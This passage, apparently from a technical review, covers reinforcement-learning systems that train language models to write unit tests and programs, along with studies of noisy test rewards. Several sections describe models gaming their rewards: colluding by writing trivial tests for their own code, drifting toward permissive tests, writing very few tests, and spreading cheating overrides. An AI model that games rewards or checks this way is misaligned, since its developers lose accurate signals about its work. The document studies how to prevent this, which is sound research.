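R_acc rewards a correct expected output, R_attack rewards a successful attack, and R_format rewards a correctly formatted answer. The three rewards have equal weight. If each is worth one point, a well-formatted test earns 1 if its expected output is wrong, 2 if its expected output is correct but the program passes the test, and 3 if its expected output is correct and the program fails the test.

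The researchers tried other rewards to see whether they could get more usable attacks. To measure the inputs separately, they paired each one with the reference solution's output and checked whether the wrong program failed:

| What the reward counted | Right expected output | Input breaks the program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs and breaking inputs, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
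| Only successful attacks | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All three parts of the standard reward | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

The first reward produced many more inputs that broke the program, but the model got fewer of their answers right. The share of usable attacks stayed near 30% throughout.

The first reward also seems to have made the model choose harder inputs in general. With that reward, the model predicted the right output for 48% of the inputs that broke the program and 39% of those that didn't, compared with 63% and 72% with the second reward. The 30% isn't a firm limit, though, because the best run on fixed programs elsewhere in the paper reached 34.0%.

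ATGen also replaces programs once the test writer has learned to catch their bugs. It prompts GPT-4o-mini for new solutions to the same problem and looks for one that passes the generated test but fails a human-written one. It doesn't request wrong programs, because deliberately planted bugs might not resemble natural ones. In the *adaptive* version, it searches only when the test writer has caught the bug in the current program.

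These results cover 911 wrong programs that the researchers kept out of training. The hardest third are the programs that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct caught least often.

| Test writer | Right expected output | Successful attacks | Successful attacks, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
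| ATGen 7B, fixed programs | 71.6% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| ATGen 7B, adaptive | 74.4% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on fixed programs, which added almost 20 points to the rate of successful attacks. The adaptive search added three more. Perhaps the search added so little because the opponent, GPT-4o-mini, stays the same throughout training, and the system only selects from what that model writes.

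Allowing more attempts per problem had diminishing returns. Programs that had got past a test made up 17.1% of the training programs with up to 10 attempts, 23.0% with up to 20, and 23.7% with up to 30. Between the 10-attempt and 30-attempt limits, the share of expected outputs that were correct fell from 74.1% to 70.7%, while the share of inputs that broke the program rose by only two percentage points.

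### TCS: sound tests first

A reward given only for successful attacks can be too rare to learn from. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the start to write sound tests that a given program would fail, and for a long time it received almost no reward. Their system, TCS (Test Cases Scaling), therefore trains in two stages.

Let C* be the reference solution, C the program under attack, x the test's input and y its expected output. The rewards are:

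- **Stage 1:** 1 if C*(x) = y, otherwise 0.
- **Stage 2:** 1 if C*(x) = y and C(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0.

In both stages, a test that copies an example from the task description earns 0.

The order of the stages affects how often the model earns a reward. Suppose a tenth of its sound tests catch the program. If 10% of its tests are sound, 1% of all its tests earn the Stage 2 reward, and a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one success. If 75% are sound, 7.5% earn the reward, and the chance rises to 71%. The researchers switched stages when about 75% of tests were sound, which took 200 updates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

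The target programs come from the model's own recent attempts at the training tasks. The system stores them for a limited number of updates, so the test writer works on mistakes that the model still makes. At the start of Stage 2, the system empties this store and from then on admits only programs that run but fail at least one trusted test. A test only has to catch the program it targets. Making that program crash or time out also counts, as long as the reference solution gives the expected output.

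Xu and colleagues tested whether Stage 2 was worthwhile by using the generated tests to choose among 16 programs per task, after filtering with a public test. The generated tests raised accuracy over the public test by 0.9 percentage points with Stage 1 training alone, and by 3.1 points with the same amount of training split across both stages. Sound tests alone therefore helped little with programs that had already passed a public test.

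### Code-A1: two models with opposing rewards

Code-A1 trains the code writer and the test writer as separate models, both starting from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder. For each question, the code writer produces eight programs. The test writer reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests for it.

The system then checks every test against a reference solution. It discards tests whose inputs cause errors and tests that repeat another in the suite. If only the expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test, but the mistake still counts against the test writer.

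The system also keeps a *Mistake Book*, which lists the tests that earlier programs failed on each question. Each new failure adds one to a test's count, each pass subtracts one, and the system removes the test when its count reaches zero.

Let P_old be a program's pass rate on the tests in the Mistake Book and P_new its pass rate on new ones. The code writer earns

R_code = ½ (P_old + P_new)

with P_new averaged over the suites written for that program. The test writer earns

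R_test = αV + (1 − α) × ½ (P_old − P_new + 1)

where V is the share of its tests that were valid before any correction. If the Mistake Book has no tests for the question, the code writer earns P_new, and the second part of the test writer's reward becomes (1 − α)(1 − P_new).

The weight α decides which kind of suite wins. Suppose a program passes 80% of its old tests, and the test writer produces these three suites:

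| Suite | Valid tests | New tests the program passes | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Well aimed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Hard, with every answer wrong | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |

The well-aimed suite is best only at the middle setting of α. When α is 0, the best suite is the one whose answers the model couldn't predict, and when α is 1, it is the easy suite.

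Experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model followed this pattern. The researchers scored test writers by multiplying the share of valid tests by the *mutation score*, the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests catch. The untrained model scored 3.6%, and training with α at 0.5 raised the score to 7.1%. With α at 0, training became unstable and the score reached only 3.9%. With α at 1, the model ended up writing trivial tests.

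The old tests probably affect the test writer's training less than the formula suggests. GRPO compares suites written for the same program, so P_old is the same for the whole group and cancels out of the advantages. Only the factor of ½ remains, which gives difficulty less weight once the Mistake Book has entries.

For the code writer, the old tests matter more. Without them, it could fix the bug under attack, bring back an old one and still earn the full reward. The researchers removed one feature at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter system:

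| Version | Valid tests | Mutation score | Average code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 27.1% | 26.4% | 57.0% |
| No Mistake Book | 25.5% | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Test writer can't see the program | 23.8% | 23.5% | 55.0% |
| Test writer gives inputs only | 11.2% | 21.7% | 56.6% |

Removing the Mistake Book hardly affected the tests but lowered code accuracy, which is consistent with the code writer forgetting earlier fixes. The evidence is mixed, because accuracy fell by three points on one of the three benchmarks but rose slightly on another. Hiding the program from the test writer lowered code accuracy the most.

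In the last row, the reference solution supplied every expected output during training. The test writer learned to find difficult inputs faster, but it became worse than the untrained model at writing complete tests. Code accuracy fell by less than half a point. Learning to predict expected outputs therefore seems to matter mainly for later use, when no reference solution is available.

### When one model plays both roles

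Training one model takes less memory than training two, but a model that writes both the programs and the tests might write easy tests for itself. Code-A1 calls this *self-collusion*.

The incentive is easy to see if one number combines both rewards. With an empty Mistake Book, a program and its suite together earn

P_new + αV + (1 − α)(1 − P_new) = (1 − α) + α(P_new + V)

The reward is highest when every test is valid and the program passes them all. The reward for passing is larger than the reward for finding bugs, and trivial tests earn the maximum whether or not the program is correct.

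GRPO weakens this incentive because it compares test suites with each other and doesn't credit a lenient test with the reward of the program it lets through. Code-A1's experiments don't show how often collusion would happen, because the researchers prevented the single-model system in the comparison from seeing its programs when it wrote tests, to rule out collusion.

TCS uses one model for both roles and lets the test writer see the programs. It avoids the problem because only the dataset's trusted tests affect a program's reward, so writing an easy test doesn't help the model's programs. CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also keeps generated tests out of a program's reward. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per task, and each program earns one point for every trusted test it passes.

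Easy tests can still win without any collusion if the test writer's own reward is badly chosen. CURE has no reference solutions, so it treats programs that pass every trusted test as correct. One simple reward would be 1 for any test that all the correct programs pass. A trivial test earns that every time. CURE instead uses this rule:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
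- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 4 of the 16 programs are correct and 12 are wrong:

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound and discriminating | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Unsound, matches a common bug | 0 | 7 | 0 | −7 |
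| Unsound, matches no program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test scores lowest when it repeats a mistake that many wrong programs make, and such tests also do the most harm to the ranking. A test that every program fails does no harm to the ranking and scores 0. The scoring rule comes from an estimate of how far a test moves correct programs ahead of wrong ones on average, and whether pass counting works depends on that same lead. The rule needs at least one correct program in the sample to distinguish sound tests from unsound ones.

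The researchers compared the two rewards on a 14-billion-parameter model. After training with the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of sound tests and 14.7% of unsound ones. CURE's rule improved these figures to 36.5% and 9.1%.

Nunez (2026) calls the drift toward trivial tests "permissiveness collapse" in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, and proposes a reward that measures how much a test's results reveal about which programs are correct. If two of four programs are correct and only those two pass, the test gives one bit of information, enough to fully separate the correct programs from the wrong ones. A test that every program passes gives none. A test that only the wrong programs pass would also give one bit, so the reward counts only tests on which better programs tend to do better.

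Another way to discourage trivial tests is to reward branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a test writer with only 0.6 billion parameters this way, using correct programs and no adversary. A test that crashed earned −2, one with a wrong expected output earned −1.5, and one that passed earned its coverage c. The model still preferred ordinary inputs and neglected edge cases. The researchers then replaced c with

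(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

which makes the last few branches worth more. If α is 3, raising coverage from 50% to 60% adds 0.08 to the reward, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.27.

Coverage doesn't guarantee that tests catch faulty programs. In the three-number task, the human-written tests already run the reference solution's code for skipping a repeated number, yet the faulty program passes them all.

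### Too many wrong tests, or too few tests

UTRL's main reward gives the test writer little reason to avoid wrong tests, because it counts only the programs that a suite catches and the system ignores wrong tests. The test writer sees only the task and writes a whole suite. The system discards the tests that the reference solution fails, runs the rest on eight programs from the code writer, and computes D, the share of programs that fail at least one test. If the suite catches six of the eight, D is 0.75, however many wrong tests the system discarded.

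UTRL therefore adds a second term:

R = 0.85 × D + 0.15 × (sound tests / max(total tests, 12))

The `max` in the denominator prevents another shortcut. If the second term were the share of tests that are sound, a suite with one trivial test would score 1. With a minimum of 12, it scores 1/12. When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum, the model ended up writing very few tests, all of them trivial.

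They also varied the weight on D. The share of sound tests was 64.3% with no weight on D, 57.2% with the standard weight of 0.85, and 49.7% with all the weight on D. The standard weight was best for choosing among programs, even though a smaller share of its tests were sound than with no weight on D. In a second measurement, taken during training, more than 65% of the tests were sound with the standard reward.

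Code-A1 avoids the problem of short suites by requiring exactly five tests. TCS asks for one test at a time. Xu and colleagues would prefer to ask for several at once, which would take less computation, but they expect a model to exploit a reward based on the number or proportion of sound tests.

### How good the tests became

CURE produced some of the largest gains in soundness. On LiveCodeBench tasks, it raised the share of correct expected outputs from 28.6% to 57.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 35.7% to 81.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 50.9% to 86.8% for Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering.

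Code-A1's gains were smaller. These are the results for its 7-billion-parameter test writer, with five tests per function:

| Training | Valid tests | Mutation score | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 51.3% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written tests | 28.7% | 50.9% | 14.6% |
| One model in both roles, programs hidden | 35.1% | 55.6% | 19.5% |
| Code-A1 | 37.2% | 53.1% | 19.7% |

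Adversarial training helped, unlike imitating human tests, but using two models instead of one added little to test quality. At all three model sizes, Code-A1 wrote more valid tests than the single model but had a lower mutation score.

The choice of starting model may matter as much as the training method. On the same benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with CURE had a combined score of 21.3%, higher than that of Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter model. CURE's 7-billion-parameter model wrote valid tests 23.7% of the time on this benchmark, far less often than on LiveCodeBench. Percentages from different benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

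Lee and colleagues used a different measure, which doesn't require every test to be sound. They scored 128 programs per task with generated tests and again with trusted ones, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical. UTRL raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.79 for Qwen3-4B, about level with GPT-4.1 at 0.80, and a 14-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. This is consistent with the section on ranking, since it suggests that a suite can rank programs fairly well even if a large share of its tests are wrong.

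### Where the right answers come from

None of these systems learned what counts as a right answer from programs and tests alone:

| System | Who writes the programs | Trusted material used in training |
|---|---|---|
| ATGen | GPT-4o-mini, which isn't trained | Reference solutions and human-written tests |
| TCS | The model that writes the tests | Reference solutions and tests |
| Code-A1 | A second model, also trained | Reference solutions |
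| UTRL | A second model, also trained | Reference solutions |
| CURE | The model that writes the tests | Tests |

The CURE paper emphasizes that its method needs no reference code. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that the method still depends on reference supervision, because trusted tests decide which programs count as correct. They also distinguish what a system needs during training from what it needs afterwards. A trained test writer can work from a task description alone, even if every reward in its training depended on a reference solution.

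A reference solution can be stricter than the task. In the three-number example, the tests compare the whole list of answers, although the task doesn't specify an order. A correct program that gives the same sets in a different order would fail, and a test writer trained on that reference could earn rewards for tests that reject it.

Liang and colleagues recommend testing a finished test writer on errors from models that played no part in its training, since it may have learned to catch only the kinds of errors one opponent makes. ATGen's attack rates don't meet that standard, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the incorrect programs for both training and evaluation. The UTRL comparison comes closer, because its 128 programs per task came from four models, including GPT-4o and two larger versions of Qwen3, and only the smallest of the four had been the test writer's opponent.

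## The same tests used for selection and for training

A developer with a good test writer can use its tests to choose among programs, to train the model that writes the programs, or both. Researchers tried both uses with Code-A1, TCS and ATGen, three of the adversarial systems from the previous section. In Code-A1 and TCS, selection alone and training alone gave similar average gains, and combining them did best. But selection requires generating many programs for every request, while training is done once, so the better choice depends largely on how many requests the model will serve.

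### Selecting, training and doing both

Wang and colleagues compared the options using Code-A1's 3-billion-parameter models. For selection, the code model generated 16 programs per task, and the test model generated 16 test suites from the task description alone. The researchers chose the program that passed the most tests as the answer.

| Code writer | Selection tests from | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
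|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | no selection | 77.63% | 63.12% | 41.78% | 60.84% |
| Untrained | untrained test writer | 82.32% | 70.63% | 42.45% | 65.13% |
| Untrained | trained test writer | 82.93% | 70.90% | 43.63% | 65.82% |
| Trained | no selection | 83.52% | 69.07% | 45.85% | 66.15% |
| Trained | untrained test writer | 84.76% | 71.69% | 45.91% | 67.45% |
| Trained | trained test writer | 85.37% | 71.96% | 46.09% | 67.81% |

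With the trained test writer, selection added 4.98 points to the untrained code writer but only 1.66 to the trained one, so the two methods seem to fix many of the same mistakes. On MBPP+, selection did better than training, but training did better on BigCodeBench, where tasks call functions from many libraries.

Most of the benefit of selection didn't depend on adversarial training, since selecting with the untrained test writer's tests gave 4.29 of the 4.98 points. The untrained writer's tests also worked fairly well as rewards. In a separate experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models, training on a fixed set of them raised average accuracy from 51.2% to 55.4%. Tests from the trained writer raised it to 56.8%, slightly above the 56.2% from human-written tests.

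For TCS, Xu and colleagues drew 16 programs per task on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench, with one generated test per program. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| | TACO | LiveCodeBench | Average | Average, including runs with public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one program | 14.36% | 28.56% | 21.46% | 21.46% |
| Selection only | 18.67% | 43.01% | 30.84% | 33.46% |
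| Training only | 24.09% | 37.03% | 30.56% | 30.56% |
| Both | 35.35% | 48.79% | 42.07% | 44.57% |

The last column is the paper's overall average. For selection, it includes runs that first filtered the programs with public tests, which makes selection look better than training. TACO has no public tests, so the researchers used the first scoring test instead, and those runs chose programs partly by a test that also scored them. Without public-test filtering, selection and training tied on average, but training did better on TACO and selection did better on LiveCodeBench.

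Selection helped TCS slightly more after training (11.5 points) than before (9.4), unlike in Code-A1. The same TCS model writes both programs and tests, so training also improved the tests. An experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model separated the two skills on TACO:

| Trained to write | One program | Best of 16, chosen by the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.63% | 5.78% |
| Programs only | 11.16% | 11.92% |
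| Tests only | 7.85% | 15.35% |
| Both | 12.31% | 20.52% |

Training a model to write programs barely improved selection. Training it to write tests and then selecting among generated programs gave better answers than training it to write programs, but this required generating 16 programs for each answer.

Li and colleagues used ATGen's test generator for both selection and training. When selecting code for APPS problems with ten tests, it scored 35.00%, compared with 30.67% for the older test generator UTGen and 38.33% for human-written tests. More than ten tests brought little further improvement. When its tests supplied the training rewards, a 3-billion-parameter code generator clearly outperformed those trained with tests from UTGen or from an untrained Qwen model, on both APPS and Codeforces problems.

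The training curves suggest why the untrained model's tests did badly. The reward was the average of three parts: correct format, correct tags and the pass rate. With the untrained model's tests, the reward leveled off at about 0.7. The code writer had full marks for format and tags, so its pass rate must have stayed near 0.1. With ATGen's tests, the reward kept rising.

None of these experiments used equal computation for selection and training, so they don't show which use gets more from a given amount. Even the "selection only" results with Code-A1's trained test writer depend on a training run. The tests also differed between the two uses. TCS used only trusted tests to reward programs, and Code-A1 corrected the expected outputs of its generated tests during training, which it can't do when a user asks for a program.

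### When training pays for itself

The TCS paper reports that training the 7-billion-parameter model took 960 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Generating 16 programs and 16 tests for each of 1,000 TACO problems took 32 GPU-hours, or 0.032 GPU-hours per problem. One test used about a third as many tokens as one program.

Suppose that:

- selection with the untrained model is as accurate as one program from the trained model, which was roughly true on average without public tests;
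- time is proportional to the number of tokens, and training doesn't change the length of the programs;
- running the tests costs nothing.

If a program costs g GPU-hours and a test costs 0.33g, one request with selection costs 16g + 16 × 0.33g, or about 21.3g. Setting this equal to 0.032 gives g = 0.0015. Selection therefore costs about 0.0305 GPU-hours more per request than a single program, and training pays for itself after

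960 / 0.0305 ≈ 31,500 requests

| Requests | Selection, GPU-hours | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 962 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 975 |
| 31,500 | 1,008 | 1,007 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 1,110 |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 2,464 |

A service that handles a million requests a day would reach the break-even point in about 45 minutes, while a research group with a few thousand tasks might never reach it. Generating 4 programs per request instead of 16 would raise the break-even point to about 148,000 requests, but selection would then help less.

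The estimate leaves out some of the work involved in both selection and training. Selection runs 16 programs on 16 tests, or 256 test runs per request, which could matter for large software projects with slow tests. A developer rarely gets training right the first time, and ten training runs instead of one would raise the break-even point to 315,000 requests. Training also needs trusted data. TCS used 6,318 problems with reference solutions and at least 50 tests each.

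Adding selection to the trained model takes the same extra 0.0305 GPU-hours per request and raised TCS's average accuracy by another 11.5 points. A developer could reserve selection for requests where a wrong program would do the most harm.

### How much better tests help

Selection and training both suffer when wrong programs pass the tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. For CodeContests, it reports the same 46% as the AlphaCode study, but describes all of those programs as correct and too slow.

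HardTests, a collection built by He and colleagues, contains 26,600 contest problems. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote some small inputs directly and wrote programs to generate larger ones. For some of these programs, it first described several wrong or slow ways to solve the problem, then wrote code to produce inputs on which they would fail. The researchers ran up to eight human solutions to get the expected outputs, and kept a set of tests only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Using GPT-4o cost about $0.23 per problem.

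*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why targeted inputs matter. A task lists the heights of squares in a row and asks for the longest possible walk to the right without stepping up. A slow program starts at every square and walks as far as it can. It finishes quickly on random heights because each walk soon ends, but on 100,000 squares in descending order it needs about five billion steps and runs out of time.

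To measure the quality of the tests, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of official tests or online judges. *Precision* is the share of passing programs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that pass. These are the results for programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over four difficulty levels:

| Tests | Precision | Precision, hardest level | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
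| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| HardTests | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

When the tests are used for selection, 82% of the programs that pass TACO's tests at the hardest level are wrong, compared with 44% for HardTests. Better tests make less difference when a stronger model writes the programs. For GPT-4o's programs, average precision was 87.8% with TACO's tests and 93.2% with HardTests. For programs written by people, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO (79.1% against 81.5%) but much higher recall.

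The effect on training is harder to measure. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning on its own failing programs | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on a random choice of its programs | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on its own passing programs | 36.0% | 60.0% |
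| Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Reinforcement learning did better with HardTests than with TACO's tests on the same problems. The difference was about eight problems out of 105 on pass@10 and fewer than three on pass@1, so repeating the experiment could give quite different numbers.

Fine-tuning on passing programs worked better than fine-tuning on failing or random ones, though it still lowered pass@1. HardTests sorted the programs in every case, so the results don't show how much worse fine-tuning would have worked with weaker tests.

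*HardTests*, the paper that introduced the dataset, also reports that test quality made no difference in distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's answers. This may be because a strong model's failed answers still contain many useful steps, as the earlier experiment with incorrect mathematics solutions suggested.

### Random errors in the reward

HardTests reduced false passes and false failures at the same time, so its results don't show which of the two does more harm in training. Other researchers have added errors to the rewards deliberately. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a correct program earns the reward with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The important quantity is

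J = TPR − FPR

which is the average difference in reward between a correct program and a wrong one. If 10% of correct programs fail and 20% of wrong ones pass, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. As long as J is positive, training favors correct programs on average, and the theory predicts that the errors mainly slow it down.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much error in the reward a model can tolerate during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with a pass-rate reward. In the main experiment, each time a task came up, they chose at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of programs. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, though at 20% the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about two points, and performance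 dropped sharply at 40%. Zhang (discussed below) cites this study as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise, but the current version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* doesn't claim a safe threshold.

This kind of error is unusually mild, and the algebra shows why. Reversing the results turns each reward r into 1 − r and the mean μ into 1 − μ, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Every advantage A therefore becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

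(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

With p at 20%, the update is still in the right direction on average, but at 60% of its usual strength. Errors that affect programs independently can also change their order within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results independently, the final score was 0.852, compared with 0.884 without errors and 0.883 when they reversed whole groups. They ran the version with independent errors only twice, so the comparison is rough.

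They also varied false passes and false failures separately, but their design can't show which is worse. For each group, they randomly chose whether to count every passed test as failed and, separately, whether to count every failed test as passed. If only one of these happens, all the programs get the same reward and the group gives no update. If both happen, the advantages reverse. With false failures in 20% of groups and no false passes, 80% of groups give a normal update and 20% give none. The result is the same with false passes in 20% of groups and no false failures.

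A more realistic experiment replaced test execution with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges correctly identified more than 90% of the true passes, but the smaller one produced more false passes. This suggests that false passes caused the worse result, though the judges differed in other ways and each had only one run. Plesner and colleagues also point to earlier work in mathematics in which reducing false failures improved training.

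### Errors that repeat every time

Real test suites repeat the same errors rather than making new random ones. If a task's tests miss a bug, every program with that bug passes, so the false-pass rate for those programs is 100%, and sampling more of them doesn't correct the reward.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks with GRPO. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same.

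The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on held-out tasks, scored by the extra kind of test, they did only 0.20 points worse (90% confidence interval: −0.42 to 0.74). Two other small models also stayed within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand.

The false passes probably did little harm because they rewarded mistakes that the model already made. When a correct program and a false pass appear in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor one over the other. Only about 12% of the groups with false passes had no correct program among those that passed. The share of false passes also didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long.

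Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, such as by rejecting correct code or using inputs that broke the task's rules. The stricter suite therefore also produced false failures, which may have offset some of its advantage.

Repeated false passes can do more harm in other settings. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false passes made training stall or collapse, while random ones did not. The overrides described in the section on cheating spread quickly because one trick worked on every task, whereas a bug that the tests miss in an MBPP task usually helps the model only on that task. HardTests also used harder problems, where far more of the passing programs were wrong.

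A developer can find the tasks with weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, computed the share that failed the extra ones. Tasks with a higher share tended to be the ones where false passes later earned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where the share was above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Improving the tests for those tasks first would remove most of the false rewards.

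### Whether training leaves less to choose from

Selection can only help if at least one of the sampled programs is correct, and training may make the samples more alike. But a smaller gain from selection doesn't prove that this has happened. Take 100 tasks and two possible results of training:

| | Always solved | Solved half the time | Never solved | One program | Perfect choice among many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
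| Before training | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| More consistent | 70 | 10 | 20 | 75% | 80% |
| Narrower | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75% | 75% |

In the second row, selection adds 5 points instead of 20, although the model can still solve every task it could solve before. The third row is the only one where it can no longer solve some of those tasks. Code-A1's drop from 4.98 points to 1.66 could reflect either change, and the published results don't include the pass@16 figures that would show which one occurred.

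Some experiments do show a loss, such as the Lean experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues, where the original model overtook the GRPO-trained one given enough attempts. Others show the opposite, including one in which reinforcement learning with HardTests raised Qwen3-4B's pass@10 by 8.6 points and its pass@1 by only 0.9, so a good selector would have improved results more than before. Training on the Manufactoria puzzles also enabled a model to solve puzzles it never could before.

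TCS's trained model also became more accurate on TACO as it sampled more programs. With one public test and the model's own generated tests, accuracy rose from 24.1% with one program to 33.8% with 4 and 39.4% with 16. The programs evidently still varied enough for selection to work.

Consistency and range can also change separately. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 40% of groups, pass@1 fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but pass@16 matched that of the model trained without errors. Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests made Qwen3-4B slightly worse on pass@1 and slightly better on pass@10. A developer who plans to select among 16 programs should therefore compare models on pass@16 as well as pass@1.
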